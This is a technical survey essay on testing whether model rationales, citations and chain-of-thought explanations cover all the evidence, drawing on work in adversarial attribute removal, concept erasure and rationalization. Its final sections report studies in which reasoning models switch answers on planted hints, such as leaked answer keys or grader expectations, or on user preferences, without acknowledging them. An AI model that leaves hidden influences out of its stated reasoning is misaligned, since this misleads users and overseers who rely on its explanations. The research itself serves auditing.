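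Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found adversaries failing in this way on a related problem. They trained a network to turn each tweet into a vector from which a classifier could predict the tweet's sentiment. An adversary learned to predict the author's race from the same vector, and the network learned to make it fail. The race labels were themselves inferred from the author's location and wording. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% on tweets that the network had never seen.

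They repeated the test with gender and age, and with a second task, which was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. The table shows how often a newly trained classifier recovered the attribute. Each attribute has two equally common values, so the accuracies convert directly into bits.

| Task and hidden attribute | No adversary in training | With an adversary | Leakage left is at least (bits) |
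|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.010 |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.050 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.021 |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.015 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information in every case, but less than the training adversary's score suggested. That score was always within four points of chance, as if nearly all the information had been removed. Fresh classifiers still recovered the attributes with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, even from the tweets on which the adversary had trained, so memorised training data do not explain the difference.

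Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged the adversary, increased its weight in the loss, and trained against several adversaries at once. In the sentiment task, five adversaries reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%. With two, recovery was 57.4%, worse than with one, and with ten the network could no longer learn the task. No setting removed an attribute completely, and no method worked best in every case.

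One possible reason is that some of the evidence lies in rare words. The researchers trained ten fresh classifiers and looked at tweets whose author's race at least nine of them got right. These tweets contained rarer words, such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand", than the tweets on which the classifiers were split. The researchers hypothesise that training had not adjusted the vectors for rare words often enough to remove what they reveal about race. An adversary that reads complements probably misses rare words too. It will learn to detect "idiot" long before it learns a slur that appears in three comments, although a moderator would want to see both.

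A selector has fewer ways to hide evidence than the network in these experiments, which could rearrange information in its vectors freely. A selector can only keep or remove words, so the complement is still ordinary language, and a good pretrained language model should be able to interpret most of it. An audit with several strong, freshly trained adversaries is therefore more convincing for rationales than for hidden vectors. It is still only a search for evidence, and a failed search is better support for completeness when the adversaries are stronger.

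Researchers have looked for stronger guarantees when erasing information from the vectors inside language models. LEACE edits the vectors so that their average is the same for both values of an attribute, which prevents any linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe on the data used for the edit must therefore score at chance, so its failure is no evidence that the attribute is hidden in new data or from nonlinear classifiers.

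Nonlinear classifiers can recover a lot of information after erasure. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several earlier erasure methods on vectors from a fine-tuned BERT model. On three datasets, nonlinear classifiers could still predict the hidden attribute at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, even after the best of these methods had been applied.

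Their own method replaces the trained adversary with a direct measure of statistical dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n texts, the usual estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) × trace(K H L H)

where K records how similar each pair of vectors is, L records how similar their labels are, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when similar vectors tend to have similar labels. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value is zero if and only if vectors and labels are independent, so there is no adversary whose poor training could hide a dependence. An auditor could apply the same measure to vectors that a language model computes from the complements. But the auditor has only a finite sample, and Akbari and colleagues have to assume that any dependence is smooth. A rare slur that settles the label in a few comments would hardly change the estimate.

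Later work has not removed the doubt. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that it is uncertain whether existing nonlinear methods remove an attribute or only make it harder to recover. They prove that their own method erases the attribute perfectly if the processed vector is independent of it and the original vector can be reconstructed exactly from the two together. They acknowledge that training on finite data may not meet these conditions, and they too rely on probes and dependence tests to check the result. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), recovering the attribute became steadily harder as the method kept fewer dimensions of the vector. Similarly, a selector can make any adversary fail by marking enough of the text, but this makes the explanation less useful.

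### Evidence that works only in combination

Even a perfect adversary can fail while part of the evidence remains in the complement. Suppose a text contains three cues, each 0 or 1. Cue C always equals the label. Cue A is a fair coin flip, independent of the label. Cue B is A xor C, so it is 1 when A and C differ and 0 when they match.

C alone determines the label, and so do A and B together, because the label is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Neither A nor B alone gives any information about the label.

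The same structure can arise in comment moderation. Suppose each comment quotes a description of an editor, either "a pathetic liar" or "a brilliant writer", and then adds either "that's you" or "the opposite of you". The comment is an attack if it pairs the insult with "that's you" or the compliment with "the opposite of you". Cue A is the quoted description, cue B is the phrase after it, and cue C is a plain insult elsewhere in the comment that appears in every attack and no harmless comment.

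The table gives the three-player loss with ideal networks, a penalty weight of 1 and a price of 0.3 per cue.

| Cues marked | Predictor's loss (bits) | Leakage (bits) | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C and A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| C and B | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The selector marks C and either A or B, whichever it happens to find. If it marks C and A, the complement contains only B, which carries no information about the label on its own, so even the best adversary would have to guess. In the moderation example, the explanation would highlight the plain insult and "a pathetic liar" but leave out "that's you", the words that apply the quotation to the editor. The commenter could reasonably reply that the quotation was about someone else.

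Whether this rationale is complete depends on what counts as relevant. The input it leaves out is no use to a classifier by itself, so the rationale passes any test based on leakage. It fails if the explanation must show every reason for the label, because the second reason needs both A and B.

He and colleagues use the same xor construction to warn that an edited vector can be independent of a sensitive attribute and still reveal it to anyone who knows one other fact. They found a milder form of the problem in 19,237 chest X-rays, where the vectors were meant to help diagnose a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. Tubes were visible in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others, so the diagnosis alone is a good clue. After LEACE had edited the vectors, they still helped to detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an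 attacker who used only the vectors did worse than one who used only the diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also found that low leakage over a whole dataset does not generally mean low leakage within each class of the main task.

Their remedy, testing with the other fact supplied, carries over to rationales. The auditor returns part of the rationale to the complement and asks whether the complement now adds anything:

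I(Y; complement | returned part) = H(Y | returned part) − H(Y | returned part and complement)

With A returned, the complement adds 1 bit of information about the label, because A alone leaves the label completely uncertain and A with B settles it. With C returned, the complement adds nothing. The auditor therefore has to try returning different parts of the rationale. A rationale of ten passages has 1,024 possible subsets, so returning a random subset each time is a practical compromise. This requires two classifiers, one that reads only the returned words and one that also reads the complement. The difference between their losses estimates how much the complement adds but does not bound it, since either classifier may be poor.

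Exact XOR patterns are probably rare in real text, where most words that matter in combination are also slightly predictive on their own. But evidence that depends on context is common, and the test is most useful for comments that quote, reply or use sarcasm.

### A budget smaller than the evidence

No adversary can make a selector mark more words than its budget allows. If people marked 18% of the words as evidence and the selector may mark only 10%, then even a selector that wastes nothing has a recall of at most

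10 / 18 ≈ 56%

In one beer-review experiment, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* measured precision with 10% of the words selected and recall with 20%. Annotators' rationales averaged about 18% of the text. At 10%, precision with the adversary was 86.5%, so recall must have been about 0.865 × 10/18, or 48%. Most of the missing 52% could not have fit in a selection that small.

The 56% limit applies when the selector can spread its budget freely over all the texts. A fixed share per text lowers the limit. Suppose evidence fills 6% of each text in one group and 30% of each text in a second group of the same size, which is still 18% on average. A selector that marks exactly 10% of every text can find all the evidence in the first group but only a third of it in the second, so it finds at most 16 of every 36 relevant words, or 44%.

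In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu and colleagues trained the same method with three budgets on reviews of beer appearance, where people had marked 18.5% of the text.

| Words selected | Highest possible recall | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 54% | 50.7% | 93.6% |
| 20.4% | 100% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| 28.6% | 100% | 93.3% | 60.6% |

At the smallest budget, the selector missed half the evidence even though its recall was close to the highest that budget allowed. Recall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing that maximum. Doubling the budget brought in most of the remaining evidence, while increasing it further to 28.6% mostly added words that people had not marked.

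A tight budget also weakens the adversary's influence on the selector. Suppose a comment contains five insults, each enough to identify it as an attack, and the selector can mark only three. At least two insults always remain, and the adversary can identify the attack from one. The adversarial penalty is therefore the same whether the selector marks three insults, one or none, so it gives the selector no incentive to mark more of them.

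An adversary may also fail when recall is well below 100%, and both results can be correct. Beer annotators marked whole sentences, including words such as "the" and "with" that reveal nothing about the rating. A selector could mark only the informative half of each sentence, missing the other annotated words but leaving the adversary no evidence about the rating. If an explanation has to match what people would mark, its recall therefore still needs a direct check.

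### Cues that only happen to predict the label

An adversary uses anything that predicts the label, so it also pushes the selector to mark coincidental cues. If the adversary does no better than chance, the selector may have marked every coincidental cue in the data along with the real evidence.

*Invariant Rationalization* describes a test in which the researchers planted a cue in 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. They split the reviews into two halves and inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, usually a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. This association held 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. They reversed it in the test reviews, where the punctuation matched the label only 10% or 30% of the time, so a model that relies on the punctuation should do badly on them.

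| Model | Accuracy on validation reviews | Accuracy on test reviews | Test reviews with the planted mark in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| Invariant rationalization | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0.00% |

The researchers did not run the three-player game. They argued that it would obviously fail, because an adversary that finds the punctuation in the complement has a clear clue to the label. The size of the clue supports their argument. Over both halves, the punctuation mark matches the label 80% of the time, so it carries 0.28 bits of information about the label. A selector that has marked every word of real criticism is still penalised for those 0.28 bits until it also marks the comma. The two-player selector has no such reason to add the comma to a rationale that already settles the label. How often a real three-player selector would mark the comma remains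 untested.

Invariant rationalization avoids the planted mark by comparing two predictors. Both receive the rationale, but one also receives a label for which half of the data the review came from. The selector's loss rises when that label improves prediction. If the rationale is only the comma, the predictor without the label has an average loss of 0.72 bits. The predictor with the label can give the comma more weight in the first half and less in the second, which lowers its average loss to 0.68 bits. Real criticism means the same in both halves, so the label doesn't improve prediction.

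Adding this comparison alone to a three-player game would not solve the problem. The selector's penalty is 0.28 bits for leaving the comma in the complement and at most about 0.05 for marking it, so with equal weights the selector would still mark it. The method also needs groups of data in which the coincidence varies in strength. The researchers knew how the planted cue varied because they had designed it. Liu and colleagues object that dividing real data into such groups requires prior knowledge about the misleading features, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that no division is likely to expose all of them.

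Changing the data avoids the conflict between the two penalties. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) builds on a three-stage procedure by Plyler, Green and Chi. They train a first selector, use its rationales to generate counterfactual texts, and train a second selector on the original and generated texts together. For example, a program might change the comments on a beer's smell from praise to complaint, switch the smell label, and leave the comments on taste alone. The same taste comments then appear with good and bad smell equally often, so an adversary that finds them learns nothing about the smell label. Perfect counterfactuals would remove the coincidental link between taste and smell from the data. In practice, the first selector sometimes marks the taste comments instead of the smell comments, and the program then rewrites the wrong words. The procedure helps as long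 as it weakens the coincidental link more than it weakens the real evidence.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that spurious correlations can arise even in clean data, where everything in the text except the true rationale is independent of the label. The selector can create them itself, for instance by selecting a neutral word mainly in positive reviews, which is a form of label encoding.

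### Judging the selection only by what remains

Liu and colleagues try to stop selectors from marking coincidental cues, but they do not group or rewrite the data to do so. Their *remaining-discrepancy criterion* is the objective described earlier, which drops the predictor's loss and rewards the selector only for how much the prediction changes when the rationale is missing.

The argument rests on the assumption that annotators assign a beer's appearance label from the comments on appearance alone. To someone who already has those comments, taste then adds nothing:

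P(label | appearance, taste) = P(label | appearance)

In a causal diagram, the appearance comments *d-separate* taste from the label, so removing the taste comments from a whole review changes the prediction no more than removing meaningless words would.

In full, the selector minimises

−KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|complement)) + λ₁ × |share of words selected − target| + λ₂ × (number of transitions)

where the outputs of a classifier trained on whole texts and complements stand in for the true probabilities. For one text, the divergence is the average of log₂[P(Y|X) / P(Y|complement)] over the labels, weighted by P(Y|X). Averaging over all texts and separating the logarithm into two terms gives H(Y|complement) − H(Y|X), which equals I(Y;X) − I(Y;complement). The criterion is therefore the adversarial term of a three-player game used alone. (One formula in the paper puts the two distributions in the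 opposite order, for which the identity does not hold, but the training loss and the code use the order given here.)

Coincidental cues also cause leakage, so the criterion starts to reward selecting them once the selector has marked the causal ones. The table compares the criterion with ordinary training, in bits, on Liu and colleagues' artificial version of the beer example. In that version, brand reputation matches each type of comment 90% of the time, and the appearance comments match the label 90% of the time.

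| Comments marked | Ordinary criterion, I(Y;rationale) | Remaining discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.198 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.531 | 0.333 |
| Both | 0.531 | 0.531 |

Marking taste first earns 0.198 bits under the ordinary criterion and nothing under the new one. If the selector has already marked appearance, the two values swap. The new criterion therefore moves the reward for the coincidental cue from the start of the search to the end. This helps at the start, when the selector might otherwise settle on taste, but it is harmful at the end if the selector can still mark more words. A three-player game with a penalty weight of 1 adds the two rewards, so it rewards the selector for marking taste whatever else it has marked.

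The causal assumption may not fit the data either. The ratings in the beer reviews come from reviewers who had the beer in front of them, not from people who read the comments afterwards. If a reviewer writes only a few vague words about appearance, praise for the taste can still help predict the appearance rating. The equation above then holds only approximately.

The remaining-discrepancy criterion fails altogether for words that are consequences of the label. *Invariant Rationalization* gives the example of a reviewer's overall verdict, which the smell rating influences. Suppose that the comments on smell match the rating 90% of the time, and that the verdict does too. If their errors are independent, removing the verdict lowers the remaining text's information about the rating from 0.742 bits to 0.531. The criterion therefore rewards a selector for marking the verdict even if it leaves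 all the comments on smell unmarked. The planted punctuation is also a consequence of the label, because the researchers chose it according to the label, so the criterion would probably fail that test as well.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on six sets of beer and hotel reviews. In 17 of 18 settings, it agreed with human annotations better than competing methods did, as measured by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The largest improvement over the best competitor was 10.4 points, on reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth, but many improvements were below two points. The table shows recall when each selector marked about 20% of the words.

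| Reviews | Marked by people | Recall, two-player | Recall, remaining discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 18.5% | 77.4% | 88.5% |
| Beer, aroma | 15.6% | 76.0% | 81.7% |
| Beer, palate | 12.4% | 60.8% | 69.6% |
| Hotel, location | 8.5% | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| Hotel, service | 11.5% | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 8.9% | 50.3% | 52.0% |

A selector trained only on the complement can thus find as much of the human-marked evidence as one trained on the rationale, and often more. On hotel cleanliness, though, it missed 48% of the marked words while selecting more than twice as many words as people had marked. Most of the words it selected there were unmarked, so the target length left plenty of room for coincidental cues. The comparison included no three-player model, so it does not show whether dropping the predictor's loss is better than keeping that loss alongside an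 adversary.

The results were also less stable when BERT, a pretrained transformer, replaced the older recurrent networks. With 10% of the words selected, the F1 score on beer appearance fell from 65.7 to 54.6, with a standard deviation of 8.8 over five runs. It was still well above the best competing result with BERT, 39.0.

### Evidence in the data and the model's own reasons

All these tests measure whether a rationale covers the evidence in the text, so even a perfect result would not show which of that evidence the model used. Liu and colleagues call the aim of this kind of training "data-centric" because it explains how a text is connected to its label, not why a particular model gave its answer.

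In the planted punctuation example, highlighting a comma does not explain why a film review is positive, but it accurately explains the prediction of a two-player model that has learned to rely on commas, and a developer would want to see it. *Invariant Rationalization* acknowledges that ordinary rationales containing such features may still report the model's behaviour faithfully. Its own selector keeps the comma out of both the predictor's input and the explanation shown to the reader, so the method changes the model as well as the explanation.

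Remaining discrepancy does not link the explanation to the prediction in this way, because no predictor has to work from the rationale. The classifier learns from whole texts and complements. If a company used the classifier to rate whole reviews, the classifier might rely on comments about taste while the rationale showed only comments about appearance. The company would have to remove the taste comments and check whether the classifier's output changed to find out.

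In a three-player game, the predictor can only have used words in the rationale, but the adversary makes this a looser limit on what influenced the decision. Suppose the predictor gives a comment a 98% probability of being an attack after reading any one of its five insults, and 99% after reading all five. A two-player rationale with a single insult shows exactly which words led to the decision, while the three-player rationale includes all five insults, four of them mainly because the adversary could have detected them if they were left out.

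Developers can examine whether the marked passages influenced the decision by removing them from the rationale, singly and in groups, and running the predictor again. Without this check, a platform can tell a commenter that five passages break its rules, if people agree that they do, but it cannot claim that all five influenced the decision.

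## Citations and written explanations from language models

A moderator can now ask a large language model to classify a comment and quote the words that support the decision, without training a selector. The three-player terms still apply to quotations and citations. The language model is the selector, the quoted or cited text is the rationale, and the complement is the rest of the text supplied to the model. An adversary would try to reach the same answer from the complement.

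In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, to classify documents and quote the evidence for each label. They used five datasets in which people had marked the evidence, including the Wikipedia comments. GPT-4 often gave the right label but missed much of the evidence. On documents it classified correctly, it quoted on average 68% of the marked evidence in reading-comprehension passages, 62% in articles comparing medical treatments and 38% in documents about health claims. It quoted 94% on the Wikipedia comments, but that average probably includes harmless comments, which contain no attacks to miss. When the models missed important evidence, it was usually because other evidence in the document made it redundant.

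Elbakian and Carton also removed the human-marked evidence and asked the models to classify the remaining text, in effect using a prompted model as the adversary. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 53% on the Wikipedia comments, but only from 81% to 72% on the treatment articles. Evidently, either people had left much usable evidence unmarked in those articles, or GPT-4 could guess the results from the topic.

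When prompted for quotations, GPT-4 reads the whole document and writes both the label and the quotations, so it can base the label on words it never quotes.

### Rewarding a citation for what its removal changes

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, train a language model to improve its citations by removing text from the context. The model answers a question about a long document with numbered sentences, and after each statement it lists the sentences that support it. Let r be one statement, C the whole context and E the cited sentences. The model calculates the probability of writing r from C, from E alone, and from C without E. These give two rewards:

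drop = log p(r|C) − log p(r|C without E)

hold = log p(r|E) − log p(r|C)

The drop is large if the statement becomes improbable once the cited sentences are gone, much like the deletion score. The hold is near zero if the cited sentences are enough by themselves, and negative if they are not. In the sum, p(r|C) cancels:

reward = log p(r|E) − log p(r|C without E)

SelfCite's reward has the same form as a three-player objective with a penalty weight of 1 and no margin, but SelfCite trains no adversary. The model that writes the answer also scores the citations, and it is never trained to answer from the uncited text. The reward therefore targets the evidence that one given model uses, which is one of the four kinds of evidence an explanation might cover.

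The training procedure is:

1. Start with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that has already learned to cite sentences.
2. Generate answers with citations for 2,000 pairs of documents and questions.
3. For each statement, sample ten alternative lists of citations and keep the one with the highest reward. Exclude lists that cite more than 384 tokens, unless they cite a single sentence.
4. Pair each original answer with a copy that has the improved citations.
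5. Train the model to prefer the improved copy, using SimPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

The improved lists tend to be slightly longer, so the model could learn simply to cite more. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues add random nearby sentences to the original list whenever it is shorter. Without this step, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens, and precision fell from 82.3 to 62.9 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents.

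On the five datasets of the LongBench-Cite benchmark, training raised the average F1 score from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten lists again at inference raised it to 79.1. A separate test on HotpotQA measured the complement's contribution. Choosing lists by the hold alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 67.0, and adding the drop raised it to 68.8. Most of that last gain came from precision, which rose from 78.1 to 81.0, while recall rose from 66.2 to 67.2.

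Recall in this benchmark measures sufficiency, since GPT-4o judges how fully the cited sentences support each statement. It does not measure completeness, because a model is not penalised for citing one good source and omitting another that contains the same information.

### Two passages that support the same answer

Suppose a report says in its introduction that a bridge opened in 1932 (sentence A) and repeats the date in an appendix (sentence B). The model writes, "The bridge opened in 1932." It gives this statement a probability of 0.9 if the context contains A, B or both, and 0.01 if it contains neither. In bits, the rewards are:

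| Sentences cited | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| A only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 6.5 | 0 | **6.5** |

Removing only sentence A or only sentence B changes nothing because the other is still there. SelfCite removes all the cited sentences together, so its reward favours citing both.

However, the model can receive this reward only if it proposes both sentences in the same list. After Chuang and colleagues removed duplicates, the ten samples contained an average of only 4.8 lists. If a third sentence also gave the date, citing two of the three would score 0, the same as citing one, and only a list containing all three would score higher.

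The drop can also be small when no evidence remains in the uncited text. Chuang and colleagues keep the question and the earlier part of the answer in place when they remove sentences, so the model can repeat a date it has already written. It may also have learned the date during its original training.

A trained adversary could help where the answering model overlooks a source. If B were a table the answering model could not read, citing A alone would score the full 6.5 bits. A second model trained to answer from the uncited text might learn to read the table and show that the uncited text still contained evidence. Such an adversary would be straightforward to build because the uncited text is easy to produce, but SelfCite's experiments do not test one.

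### Why prose has no clear complement

Suppose a model explains the removal of a comment containing five insults by writing, "The comment attacks another editor's intelligence and honesty." To construct a complement, an auditor has to decide which insults this sentence covers, and two auditors could reasonably delete different words. If the model writes "the comment is abusive throughout", the auditor might delete everything, which would leave the adversary with no evidence even though the explanation identifies no particular insult. Some influences cannot be deleted at all. For example, a job application's formal tone may affect a decision, but removing it means rewriting the application.

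An information measure can avoid deletion. Let Z be the explanation and ask how much the full input X adds to a reader's knowledge of the label Y once the reader has Z. If the model wrote Z from X without other access to the label, this is

I(Y;X|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X)

This measures only sufficiency, because it reaches zero once the explanation names one decisive insult.

The measure is more useful when its target is broader. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) train a model to keep a short running summary of a long document or conversation. A second model, the critic, scores how well the summary predicts the target, which can be the answers to questions about a document. Omitting a fact can then lower the score if a question depends on it. Jeong and colleagues argue that this reward alone could lead the summariser to invent plausible text that signals the right answers, which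 would be label encoding in prose, so they add a reward for keeping the summary tied to its source. The critic reads the summary and benefits from the same improvements as the summariser, so it resembles a predictor more than an adversary.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions in summaries by altering the source instead of deleting from it. For example, it might change a budget from $40,000 to $70,000. A language model then calculates how probable the existing summary is under the original and altered sources. The change should make a summary that mentions the budget less probable, but barely affect one that omits it. The test used 80 pairs of cases, one covering the chosen fact and one omitting it. The method ranked the covering case higher 76% to 83% of the time, depending on which of four models did the scoring. Rewording without a change of meaning weakened the results substantially,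 so the method partly detects shared wording. It also requires a list of facts to check.

### Planting evidence and looking for it in the explanation

If researchers plant evidence, they know what the explanation should mention. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledges the hint.

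Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Written hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, which gave a rate of 82.6%. The two methods disagreed widely for some hints.

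| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

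Finding the word "professor" is easier than deciding whether the reasoning presents the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. The wording of the hints probably also affects the results. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% in 2025 using less explicit hints. The model and the judging criteria may also have changed between the two studies.

People who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the chain of thought. A rough keyword count found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

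Models may leave more out of their explanations when they look things up. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, and the model either saw the preference stated or had to infer it from emails, notes or similar records. They counted a model as acknowledging the clue only if its reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Every model acknowledged the clue less often when it came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference.

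The share of all cases in which a model followed the preference without acknowledging its influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Telling the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unacknowledged influence from the user's message increased. Telling models to name every source therefore does not guarantee a complete explanation.

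Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any written account has to compress the model's computation, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They drew many samples per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, this happened close to 90% of the time for a small Gemma model and less than 50% of the time for two Llama models. Drawing more samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

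Their distinction matters when judging whether the stated reasoning is false, but a reader who needs all the evidence still needs a complete account. More attempts do not solve this problem. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but a reader given a single explanation would usually get one that omits it.

Tests with planted cues also miss influences that researchers did not think to plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for these. Its system uses language models to generate factors that might affect a decision, then flags those that change the results significantly but are not given as reasons in the chain of thought. Across seven models making decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions, it found unmentioned effects of Spanish fluency and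 formal writing, as well as known biases such as gender and race. Finding omitted factors is part of an adversary's role, but this system only audits explanations and does not train a model to improve them.

### Training with a second model

The closest training method is counterfactual simulation training, from Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. With planted cues, it works as follows:

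1. The model answers a question with a cue and again without it.
2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the model's reasoning and its answer. It predicts what the model answers without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

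Leaving out an influential cue is therefore penalised, even though nobody has defined a complement. With GPT-OSS-120B on a logical entailment task, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to new cues of a similar kind, but not to cues that count against an answer. For those, a score combining detection with the avoidance of false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 34% to 72% for cues that favour an answer. When the second question was a more general variation of the first, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points.

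Hase and Potts prompt an existing model to act as the simulator rather than training one as an adversary, and the explaining model benefits when the simulator predicts correctly. The method can also fail when evidence is redundant. If a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key are each enough to change the answer, removing only one leaves the answer the same, so the simulator can predict correctly from reasoning that mentions neither. Training would have to include questions with both removed.

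A search of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains a second model to recover evidence missing from a language model's explanation. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic against a text generator for a different purpose. The critic identifies a requirement that the text is likely to fail, an external validator checks it, and both models learn from the result. A developer could adapt this by having the critic identify evidence that an explanation omits, and having the validator remove or alter that evidence to see whether the decision changes. This adaptation is untested, and the critic would need to identify several passages at once where the evidence is redundant.
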